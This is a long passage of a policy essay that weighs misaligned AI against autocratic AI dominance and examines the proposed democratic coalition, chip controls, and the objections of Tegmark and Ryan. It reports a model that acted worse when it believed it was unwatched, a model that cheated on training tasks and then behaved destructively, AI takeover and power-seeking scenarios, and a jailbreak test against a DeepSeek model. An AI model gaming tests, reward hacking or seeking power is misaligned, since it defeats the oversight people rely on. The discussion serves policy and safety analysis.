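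Amodei uses the word "existential" for both misaligned AI and autocratic dominance. He writes that AI that is intelligent, coherent, able to act by itself and hard to control is a "recipe for existential danger", and that there is an "existential imperative" to stop the CCP from taking the lead. The first phrase clearly refers to the survival of humanity, but the second might just mean that stopping the CCP is extremely important. In June, he wrote that misbehaving AI could in extreme cases "threaten humanity itself", while autocratic repression was "potentially permanent". He treats the two outcomes as roughly comparable but never says that they are equally bad.

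He admits that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He wants to deny chips to autocracies to give democracies a buffer, so that they can be more careful "while still proceeding fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies". He doesn't say what should happen if making AI safe takes longer than the buffer allows. As written, though, his plan allows only as much caution as is compatible with staying ahead, so he accepts at least some risk of misalignment to avoid autocratic dominance.

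The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei more harshly. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" and complains that "autonomy risks" is much too polite a name for something that might kill everyone. The complaint about the name is fair, especially next to a phrase like "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare", although Amodei does write plainly about AI exterminating humanity. Amodei's January essay supports the claim about racing better than his later writing does. The law he proposed in June would let the government block a model over any of four risks, including loss of control, and he mentions no exception for a model that America needs to stay ahead. His calls in the autumn to slow down went further.

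### How the two outcomes compare

Both terms cover a wide range of outcomes. Aschenbrenner's examples of misalignment run from an AI agent that commits fraud or a research system that fakes a result to something like a robot rebellion. Autocratic dominance could mean secure rule over one country or over the world. Comparing the most extreme form of one danger with a mild form of the other makes the first look worse, so the worst cases need to be compared with each other.

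The worst case of misalignment is that everyone dies. Amodei suggests that an AI might decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. The worst autocracy would rule everyone on Earth and kill or imprison anyone who resisted. Most people would probably think extinction is worse than that, although a regime that tortured people on a large scale for generations might be worse than extinction.

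Misaligned AI might also take over and leave people alive. For those people, the main difference from a dictatorship would be that their ruler wasn't human. Amodei introduces the danger of AI takeover with a similar comparison. He says people used to worry that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union would take over the world, so it stands to reason that a much more capable "AI country" could do the same. The comparison between the two dangers is most convincing in this case, because both involve someone or something gaining enough power to impose its will on everyone else.

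Extinction is permanent, but the essays are inconsistent about how long a tyranny would last. In January, Amodei wrote of repression that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow", and by June he was describing it as potentially permanent. These are very different claims. Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain was extremely difficult to overthrow, but the country held free elections less than two years after he died. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers or police to cooperate would be harder to remove than Franco was, but the regime could last forever only if its AI also stayed loyal.

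The two risks also differ in their victims. Extinction would kill the rulers along with everyone else, so no government should want it, but rulers can benefit from tyranny. Amodei thinks the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the CCP's use of AI, while the party's leaders would gain security and power. A government that fully understood the danger of misalignment would have good reason to avoid it, but might still use AI to make itself impossible to remove if it knew how.

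The two risks differ in intent. Someone has to want a tyranny, whereas AI companies would produce a misaligned system by mistake. Other governments can threaten a dictator or bargain with him, but neither approach can prevent a mistake in training. On the other hand, a dictator will look for ways around other countries' efforts to stop him, and a capable misaligned system might do the same. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model could tell that some of the company's safety tests were tests. When its researchers altered a model's inner workings to make it believe that nobody was testing it, the model behaved worse.

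Results like these make the probability of misalignment hard to estimate, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave badly afterward. Researchers can at least study misalignment through experiments. In one, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was allowed.

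Past dictatorships give historians a rough idea of how long such regimes last, but none had the tools that Amodei describes, so they may be a poor guide to future ones. 80,000 Hours' figure of less than 1% for stable totalitarianism is therefore an informed guess. Amodei says that misalignment has "a measurable probability of happening" but doesn't estimate it. The lack of firm estimates matters most for the claim that one danger is worth risking to avoid the other, because judging that claim requires some idea of both probabilities. A reader who accepts everything the three authors say about how bad the outcomes are still can't tell whether racing would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

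### Could tyranny be as bad as extinction?

The best argument for treating autocratic dominance and misalignment as equally serious is that a tyranny nobody could ever remove would also destroy humanity's future. By Ord's test, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization, Ord lists an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

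Even a regime that ruled the whole world forever could be a terrible wrong without removing almost everything that would have made the future worth having. For example, it might ban elections but let people live long, interesting lives.

The obvious objection is that a tyranny might end, while extinction is permanent. The regime's AI could fail, its leaders could quarrel, or a ruler might one day relent, and the people still alive could use that chance to recover. The objection fits Aschenbrenner's own reason for valuing democracy, that it lets people correct their mistakes, because extinction would leave nobody to correct them.

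A defender of parity can reply that AI may remove the causes that ended past tyrannies, so the hope that an AI-backed one would end counts for little. This reply works for a permanent regime, but nobody could know at the start whether a regime was permanent, and that uncertainty affects how bad the regime is.

Philosophers disagree about how to deal with this uncertainty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys possible definitions and asks whether to judge an event by what actually follows or by what people could expect at the time. The second approach requires a further choice between looking at lost potential and looking at lost expected value.

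Suppose a dictator takes over the world and has a 50% chance of founding a regime that never ends, and that the future is worth nothing if the regime is permanent but humanity recovers completely if it falls. If we judge the takeover by its outcome, it is an existential catastrophe only if the regime lasts. If we judge it by expected value at the time, it has destroyed half of what the future was worth, whereas extinction would have destroyed all of it. It hasn't yet destroyed any of humanity's potential, if potential means the best future still possible.

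Expected value seems the most useful of these measures for people who have to decide what to do now, since they can't wait to see how long a regime lasts. By this measure, tyranny is as bad as extinction only if it's almost certain to be permanent or if life under it would be worse than no life at all. If the same dictatorship had a 5% chance of being permanent, it would be a twentieth as bad. It would still be one of the worst events in history, and its victims would suffer just as much while it lasted. But the claim that tyranny is "comparably bad" depends more on its permanence than on its cruelty, and permanence is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

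### Does it matter who builds an AI that nobody controls?

If neither Washington nor Beijing can control superintelligence, it makes little difference which of them builds it first, because it won't serve either government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, described a scenario along these lines in *AI 2027*. Rodriguez, who interviewed him in September 2025, summarizes it as a race between the United States and China that speeds up AI development and could end in a takeover by misaligned AI.

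Amodei's essay gives this objection some support. He lists his five risks side by side, but he opens the chapter on terrorism by asking readers to suppose that "the problems of AI autonomy have been solved", and the chapter on dictators builds on that one. He needs the assumption because a drone army is no use to a dictator unless it obeys him. Autocratic dominance is therefore mainly a danger if people have learned to control AI, or at least to control it well enough for a dictator's purposes. Progress against misalignment could also make tyranny easier because, as Mowshowitz points out, if an AI is able to take over, whoever controls it can take over too.

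How much the builder's politics matter depends on how likely AI is to escape control. If AI had a 90% chance of escaping no matter who built it, the builder's politics would matter in only one case out of ten, compared with 19 out of 20 if the chance were 5%. Amodei and Aschenbrenner are both closer to the optimistic end. Aschenbrenner calls himself strongly optimistic that the control problem can be solved, and Amodei rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power.

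That argument starts from the observation that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that learns to achieve many different goals might learn to seek power in general. Amodei thinks this depends on a hidden assumption that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated and have a range of humanlike motivations picked up from the human writing they train on. Mowshowitz calls this description of the argument a strawman, because power is just as useful to an AI with a hundred goals as to an AI with one. He also expects the humanlike complexity to fade as systems become more capable.

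Mowshowitz seems right that the number of goals doesn't matter much. But his point explains why an AI might seek power and doesn't show that training will produce one that does. Amodei has evidence from real models, but those models are much weaker than the ones he worries about. The disagreement leaves room for a wide range of probabilities of misalignment, and so for very different views about whether it matters who wins.

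Another reply is that who builds the AI may affect whether it escapes. Aschenbrenner worries that China might take less care than the United States and so overtake it, but he offers this only as a possibility and doesn't show that Chinese developers are less careful. Developers in the same country can also differ a lot. Amodei complains that some AI companies have been so negligent about sexualized images of children that he doubts they would deal with misalignment properly. If "the democracies" win, the winning developer could be one of these companies.

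The two catastrophes could also happen one after the other. AI might obey a dictator for long enough to give him control of the world and then stop obeying. In that case, his victory wouldn't have protected him or anyone else from misalignment.

### A shared danger or a rivalry

Misaligned AI could kill Chinese and American leaders alike, so both governments have reason to cooperate against it. Critics worry that pairing misalignment with autocratic dominance makes cooperation harder, because it casts China, which Americans need as a partner against the first danger, as the main enemy in the second. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls, but he doesn't think that an "aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. He also finds it bizarre that Amodei considers a country using AI to gain power over other countries even worse than a government using it to repress its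 own citizens. He says countries have used most technologies to gain power over others, and the United States is presumably the most likely to do so with AI.

Amodei thinks countries might agree on restraint to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." Dictatorships presumably don't want to lose control of their AI either, but in January he didn't apply the same reasoning to misalignment. He might have answered that a government gives up little by helping to stop terrorists but could lose its lead by slowing down its AI. By September he was willing to try coordinating with authoritarian governments on the pace of AI, so placing autocratic dominance beside misalignment doesn't prevent someone from seeking cooperation.

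There is also good reason to keep both dangers in view, because a remedy for one can bring about the other. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argue in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the development of superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Someone worried only about misalignment might support such a regime and so help build what a tyrant would need. Amodei similarly warns that overreacting to terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Worrying only about tyranny, on the other hand, might lead someone to race ahead with AI that nobody could control.

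This is the strongest reason for the pairing, but it applies equally to a dictator in Beijing, a president who ignored the courts, or a company with a private army of AI systems, all of which appear in some form among the threats Amodei describes. It becomes an argument about one country only when someone replaces "nobody should have unremovable power" with "the CCP must not get ahead". Anthropic takes that step when it calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The step may be justified, since China is the most likely candidate for such power, but it needs its own defense. Beijing can't be expected to agree that it should fall behind, though it could conceivably agree to rules against AI that escapes human control.

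## The entente: a coalition of democracies that leads in AI

If it would be catastrophic for an autocracy to have the best AI, one obvious remedy is for democracies to have it instead. Amodei's plan for achieving this is the *entente*, a coalition made up of democracies, at least at the start. Diplomats use the word, French for "understanding", for a partnership looser than a formal alliance. The best-known example is the Triple Entente of Britain, France and tsarist Russia before the First World War.

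### The plan of October 2024

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei offers the entente as his "current guess" at how democracies could have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its supply chain, which means the companies that design AI chips, the factories that make them and the firms that build the factories' machines. It would use the chips to train bigger models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines.

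The coalition then uses its advantage as both a stick (military superiority) and a carrot (a share in AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth). It offers this share to more and more countries if they support its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to take the same deal. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return get the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

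Amodei hopes the plan will lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, and many people in the West thought liberal democracy had won for good. He also hopes the plan will change the autocracies from within. The coalition could offer their citizens AI services that no censor can block, including an AI adviser as good at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

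That hope makes the deal harder for China's leaders to accept, because they would be conceding to a coalition that wants to help their dissidents. They might accept if they were too far behind to catch up. Until then, they would have strong reasons to steal the coalition's models, sabotage its data centers or blockade Taiwan, where most of the coalition's advanced chips come from. Amodei admits that the plan needs "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick", but he doesn't say what the coalition should do if a nuclear-armed government refuses the deal.

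In a footnote, Amodei credits the strategy's name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government, and says the paper lays out roughly the same strategy. RAND doesn't seem to have published a paper under that title, so Amodei's paragraph remains the standard account. Not all RAND researchers think in these terms. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter adversaries' military AI. They say their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

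### What changed by June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei devotes a section to the coalition and lists its goals. Members would share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries, and he endorses two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. Members would also coordinate their AI safety rules, so that a company could test its models to compatible standards across the coalition. Their police and intelligence agencies would work together against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.

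Mutual defense is also new. In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies strong enough that autocracies couldn't undermine, conquer or sabotage them, but he didn't mention a duty to defend one another. Now the members would defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI, and would make sure they jointly produce enough drones, cyberdefenses and secure computing capacity to do it. They would also share the economic benefits, for example by aligning their rules for approving medicines so that patients get AI-designed drugs sooner, and help one another through any wave of unemployment that AI causes.

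In the 2024 version, a country earned the coalition's benefits by supporting its strategy. The most important addition since then is a standard of domestic conduct. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones Amodei proposes for the United States. Courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons, governments could not use them against their own people, and agencies could not buy commercial data for mass surveillance. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards.

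This is an improvement, because a lead over China doesn't protect people whose own government uses AI against them. But the United States would have to change its laws to qualify, since Amodei says American agencies can still buy bulk data of this kind. He also promises that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, and doesn't say who would decide whether a member had broken the rules. The other members would find it hard to expel the United States, which designs most of their chips.

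The new list leaves out "scaling quickly", which was part of the 2024 plan. Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead, in the strongest position to contain and outcompete repressive regimes. But by the summer of 2026 he was placing more weight on what the coalition's members would do with AI and less on how fast they would build it.

### Three related proposals

Aschenbrenner proposed a similar plan in *Situational Awareness*, four months before Amodei. In his chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he writes that the main hope, and perhaps the only one, is for an alliance of democracies to have a healthy lead. The United States would use that lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world" and would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own. In the fourth part, "The Project", he models the alliance's inner circle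 on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

He says that offering benefits in exchange for restraint worked with nuclear weapons and is the only approach that anyone has shown to work. The history is less encouraging. The United States was the only nuclear power when it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, after both superpowers had built large arsenals. They negotiated it together once both had concluded that nobody else should have the bomb, so the agreement didn't result from the American lead.

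Altman's version is vaguer. In July 2024 he told Axios that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" and that Washington wasn't taking the situation seriously enough. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone in his proposals that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress to require safe AI, made a similar complaint in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, which agreed with him about security and export controls but called these measures insufficient on their own. The Next Web contrasts Altman with Amodei on export controls, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chips, not looser ones.

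The most carefully designed of these proposals is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI. It proposes that states make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, to share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to keep high-risk AI away from states that haven't joined. The commitments support one another, because the benefits compensate members for accepting regulation and the controls on chips stop outsiders from undercutting it. An international organization would set standards and send expert inspectors, members would review one another, and a state that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips.

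O'Keefe is unusually frank about what could go wrong. Chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so restricting them sacrifices more benefits. Nobody yet knows how well inspectors could verify what a data center is doing. Governments may go easy on their own companies, or on AI projects they run themselves. And a country might take the shared technology and then leave. India did something similar when it made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

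O'Keefe's plan also differs from the entente in its purpose. It doesn't require military superiority over anyone, so someone who thought the fear of Chinese dominance overblown could still support it. Democracies would form the core because they control the chips, but membership would be open to most states that accept the terms. O'Keefe doesn't settle whether non-democracies could join, though he thinks the framework would be seriously weakened without China if China built its own chip industry.

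### The argument in six premises

The entente's supporters need a longer argument than O'Keefe does. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner sets it out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, and autocracies will keep working on it whatever democracies do.
2. A large enough lead in powerful AI gives the country that has it dominance over the others.
3. Dominance by an autocracy would be a catastrophe.
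4. A coalition of democracies can win the lead and hold it.
5. The lead gives the coalition time to make AI safe.
6. The coalition would be a safer holder of such power than an autocracy.

The conclusion is that democracies should form the coalition, get ahead and stay ahead.

The case for the entente depends on each premise for a different reason. Without premise 1, the democracies could stop developing AI, and without premise 2, they could survive coming second. Premise 3 justifies great effort to prevent an autocratic victory. Without premise 5, the coalition might only be the first to lose control of its own AI. If premise 6 is false, the strategy replaces one dangerous ruler with another. The magazine Current Affairs attacks premise 6, calling Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

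Premises 2 and 3 are stronger for people living under an autocracy than for its neighbors, because it's much clearer how AI could help a regime control its population than how it would let one country conquer another. Outsiders can check premise 4 most directly. If it's false, democracies would run all the risks of rapid development but get little protection.

### Chips and the measured gap

The democracies' biggest advantage is in hardware. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes, falling to 2% in 2027. China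 also can't yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's older chip-making methods were good enough and that electricity would be the scarce resource. He expected China to have the edge in electricity because in a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He was right about the electricity, since Anthropic also counts cheap and abundant energy among China's strengths. But leading Chinese laboratories now name the shortage of computing power, which they blame on export controls, as a chief obstacle to better models.

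The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but warned that such estimates are uncertain.

The gap is hard to measure, partly because neither American nor Chinese companies release everything they have. Anthropic says Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. Standard tests may also miss abilities that matter to an army or a research laboratory.

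Anthropic says China stays so close with so few chips because its laboratories get around the restrictions in three ways.

Chinese AI companies smuggle American chips. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. The companies also use chips abroad. The Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centers in Southeast Asia. This was legal when Anthropic wrote in May, because American law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Finally, the companies distill American models. According to Anthropic, they open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect the models' answers on a large scale and train their own models to imitate those answers.

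Anthropic is a victim of distillation and competes with the companies it accuses, but it isn't alone in making the accusation. OpenAI and Google, which have the same commercial interest, have also condemned the practice, and the White House has published a memo on it. It is less clear how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it the "back door" on which they depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves them from investing in their own data, but neither source shows how far behind they would be without it.

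A more ordinary explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. A company that is behind can read its rivals' papers, use their products and skip the experiments that failed. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, but argues that clever methods can't replace chips because finding those methods also takes a lot of computing. That seems true, but copying a method takes much less computing than finding it.

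### How many months is a chip advantage worth?

Anthropic hopes that closing the loopholes would give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cites an estimate that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A rough calculation shows how the two figures might fit together. If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level is

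lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

If both sides quadruple their compute every year and China gets no help from better methods, an elevenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of log 11 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years. This is about 21 months, near the top of Anthropic's range.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Suppose these discoveries triple what a chip can do each year and reach China immediately. The follower's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the lag shrinks to log 11 ÷ log 12 years, a little under 12 months. At that pace, a three-month lag would mean less than a twofold advantage.

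The growth rates are only illustrations, but the formula implies that Anthropic's target is plausible only if the controls work and the best ideas don't spread too quickly. It also implies that faster progress makes the lead shorter. If AI sped up its own development until effective compute grew fiftyfold a year, an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of only seven months, though each month would matter more by then. Anthropic expects the lead to grow instead, because more compute lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, but that would happen only if the leader could keep those methods secret.

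Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could steal the weights of a finished model, which would close the gap in models overnight. The gap in chips would remain, and a country needs a great many chips to run the millions of copies that give powerful AI its power. The democracies' lead in chips is therefore probably more durable than their lead in models.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants Washington to close the loopholes by spending more to enforce the controls, limiting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and possibly passing a law that makes clear that distillation attacks are illegal. An executive at one of China's large cloud companies called the effect of supplying the restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge", though someone who wants to buy chips has a reason to say so.

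Such decisions could determine which of Anthropic's two scenarios comes about. In the good one, China has nothing to match the leading American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell theirs only to a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies, who help extend it. It also becomes easier to discuss safety with Beijing, which now has more to gain from cooperation.

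In the bad scenario, the Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI in poorer countries, which gives the CCP influence there.

The lead of several months that Anthropic reported in May 2026 is closer to the bad scenario than to the good one. In both scenarios, policy largely determines the lead in models within two years, but several years of chip controls have so far produced a lead of months. Anthropic can reply that nobody has yet enforced those controls properly. But even in the bad scenario, American laboratories are slightly ahead. It describes two countries with strong AI, which is dangerous for different reasons than an autocracy with a decisive lead would be.

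Anthropic also concedes that leading in AI takes more than having the best model. It lists four "fronts" of competition: how capable a country's models are, how widely its own businesses and government use them, how many other countries buy them, and whether its politics stay stable through the economic upheaval. China could be ahead on some of these even if its models remain less capable.

### Whether the democracies would act as a coalition

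Premise 4 is that a coalition can hold the lead, but so far hardly any coalition exists. The leading Western models come from American companies, and the most important rules come from Washington. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the forecasts about technology were holding up, but most of his political proposals had made no progress. No coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and American export controls had loosened, which is a bad sign for a strategy that needs years of consistent enforcement.

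The allies matter because Washington can't control the supply chain alone. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) notes that partners such as Japan control key inputs, can open or close their markets to AI, and have important relationships of their own with other countries. They also bear some of the costs. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers limits on ASML's sales to China necessary but warns that they reduce the revenue that funds ASML's research, on which American chips also depend.

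She also finds European doubts about depending on the United States neither irrational nor hostile, because the relationship has become so unequal. Amodei's plan would not fully remove those doubts. Members would share chips, machines, intelligence and the benefits of AI, but his list doesn't include the most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected partners. It had sound safety reasons, but an ally that gives up Chinese business for the coalition might want a firmer assurance of access than the probability that an American company will choose to include it.

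Democracies can win the lead, since they have it now, but there is much less evidence that they can hold one as large as the strategy requires. Chip controls seem to slow China down, which gives the United States a reason to keep them even if the lead never reaches the full 12 to 24 months. But a lead of several months is a weak basis for a plan in which rivals eventually stop competing.

### Tegmark's objection: a race that nobody wins

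Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, rejects the strategy even if the coalition wins. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish line. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks companies are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

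Tegmark thinks the entente makes this worse, because if the West tries to scale quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety as they race to be first. The methods companies use to make their models behave don't reassure him, because they mostly train a model not to say bad things rather than not to want them. Amodei hopes for an eternal 1991, but Tegmark expects something closer to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with a machine as Big Brother.

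If he's right about control, the strategy would fail even if the coalition had better chips, a larger lead and the best intentions, because the coalition would still be building the system that overthrows it.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could escape human control, but they think people can solve this problem, and they want the lead partly to have time to do so. Anthropic adds that American laboratories take more care. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic says that more recent releases follow the same pattern. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot,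 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers far more often than the leading American models did. But these tests measure whether a model helps criminals, not whether its makers could control something much smarter than themselves. Tegmark's doubts about such control apply to American companies as much as to Chinese ones.

His alternative is what he calls *tool AI*, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Governments would allow any AI system that met their safety standards, just as they do with drugs and aircraft. They would not allow AGI until its developers could show with numbers that it was safe, as engineers must estimate how often a jet engine will fail. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, without needing to trust the other, and could then press the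 rest of the world to follow.

This depends on both governments sharing his pessimism about controlling AGI. A government that thought it could probably control AGI would have a strong reason to keep going, especially if its rival had stopped. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unstable for the same reason. Once a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break out of the treaty and afraid that the other would. Tool AI is defined as AI that people can control, but it is hard to find out whether a given system meets that definition. Engineers can test a jet engine by running it for thousands of hours, but an AI system might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

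Still, Amodei has moved some way toward Tegmark's position. In 2024 Tegmark used the agency that certifies aircraft as a model for regulating AI, and in June 2026 Amodei did too. Both would let the government block a model's release if its makers might lose control of it. But Tegmark would also stop companies from developing potentially uncontrollable AGI until they could guarantee that it would stay under control, whereas Amodei's proposed law would mainly restrict what they release. Amodei narrowed this difference further that autumn by calling for slower development.

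### Ryan's objection: verification and legitimacy

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, welcomes Amodei's proposals for regulating AI at home but thinks his international proposals fail. Ryan (2026) points out in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the dangers don't stop at the coalition's borders. A virus that terrorists designed with AI would infect people in every country, and an AI system that escaped control would endanger members and non-members alike.

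Ryan thinks managing dangers like these requires verification and legitimacy, which a closed group will struggle to provide. Inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the risk is, including in countries the members don't trust. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped write, but developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Many of them are especially exposed because their computer systems are poorly defended and their hospitals couldn't cope with an epidemic. Ryan thinks democracies in particular damage their standing when they make rules for people who had no say in them.

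Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, illustrates his point about verification. Anyone in a member country can download its weights, but the coalition's inspectors would have no right to enter Moonshot's laboratory. Strict testing within the coalition would not cover models like this one.

Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start working out how to verify what AI developers do, give the most exposed countries a central part in setting standards, and create a body with broad membership that could restrict the most dangerous systems. He cites the nuclear age as a precedent, because it produced treaties and inspections for rivals as well as friends. He acknowledges that this doesn't always work, and takes that as a reason to start early. In 2001, for example, the United States walked away from a decade of negotiations on how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

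Amodei could reply that his coalition is also meant to include everyone eventually. The European Union began with six countries and now has 27, and few of the later members would have joined a union that tried to please all of them from the beginning. O'Keefe offers a compromise with Ryan's position, in which the countries that would receive the benefits help design the whole agreement from the start.

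Time is another problem for Ryan. The treaty on nuclear weapons came 23 years after Hiroshima, and in June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if progress continued for another year or two. A handful of allies could agree on rules much sooner than the General Assembly, and they could enforce those rules by refusing to sell chips.

A worldwide body could do more about some dangers than others. It could plausibly require tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because every government, including China's, benefits from such tests. China seems much less likely to let the same body decide how its police may use AI. The coalition can't decide that either, but it can at least refuse to supply China with the chips.

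## Whether there is a race and whether it could be stopped

The entente rests on the premise that autocracies would keep developing powerful AI even if democracies slowed down. In January 2026 Amodei was sure they would, and he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

He gives three reasons. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will build it nearly as fast. Its economic and military value is enormous. And there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt. If every company in the democratic world stopped, he concludes, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". By September he was asking for a slower pace, so he evidently no longer thinks slowing down is hopeless, at least among American companies.

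The simplicity of the recipe also suggests that the race could be slowed. If the ideas are easy to come by, chips are the scarce ingredient, and Amodei's own strategy assumes that withholding chips can slow autocracies for a few years. Democracies therefore have some influence over how fast China moves. Only a small number of factories make the chips, which makes it possible to withhold them and would also make it easier to count them, as any treaty would require.

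How fast China would continue also matters. Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American models, partly by distilling them. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and would have to pay for their own failed experiments. They might continue but take much longer to reach powerful AI than their current lag of some months suggests.

Amodei assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, that it would not accept limits, and that nobody could verify its compliance if it did. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

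### What China is trying to do

Some Chinese companies openly want to build very advanced AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step toward "artificial superintelligence". Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to computing infrastructure, although Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each spent more than that on their own infrastructure in 2025 alone.

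China's government has put more emphasis on using AI. Its 2017 national plan did aim to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, but the headline targets of its August 2025 "AI Plus" program are for adoption. AI agents, smart devices and similar applications should reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, also notes evidence that the United States may be focusing more on frontier models and China more on spreading them through the economy.

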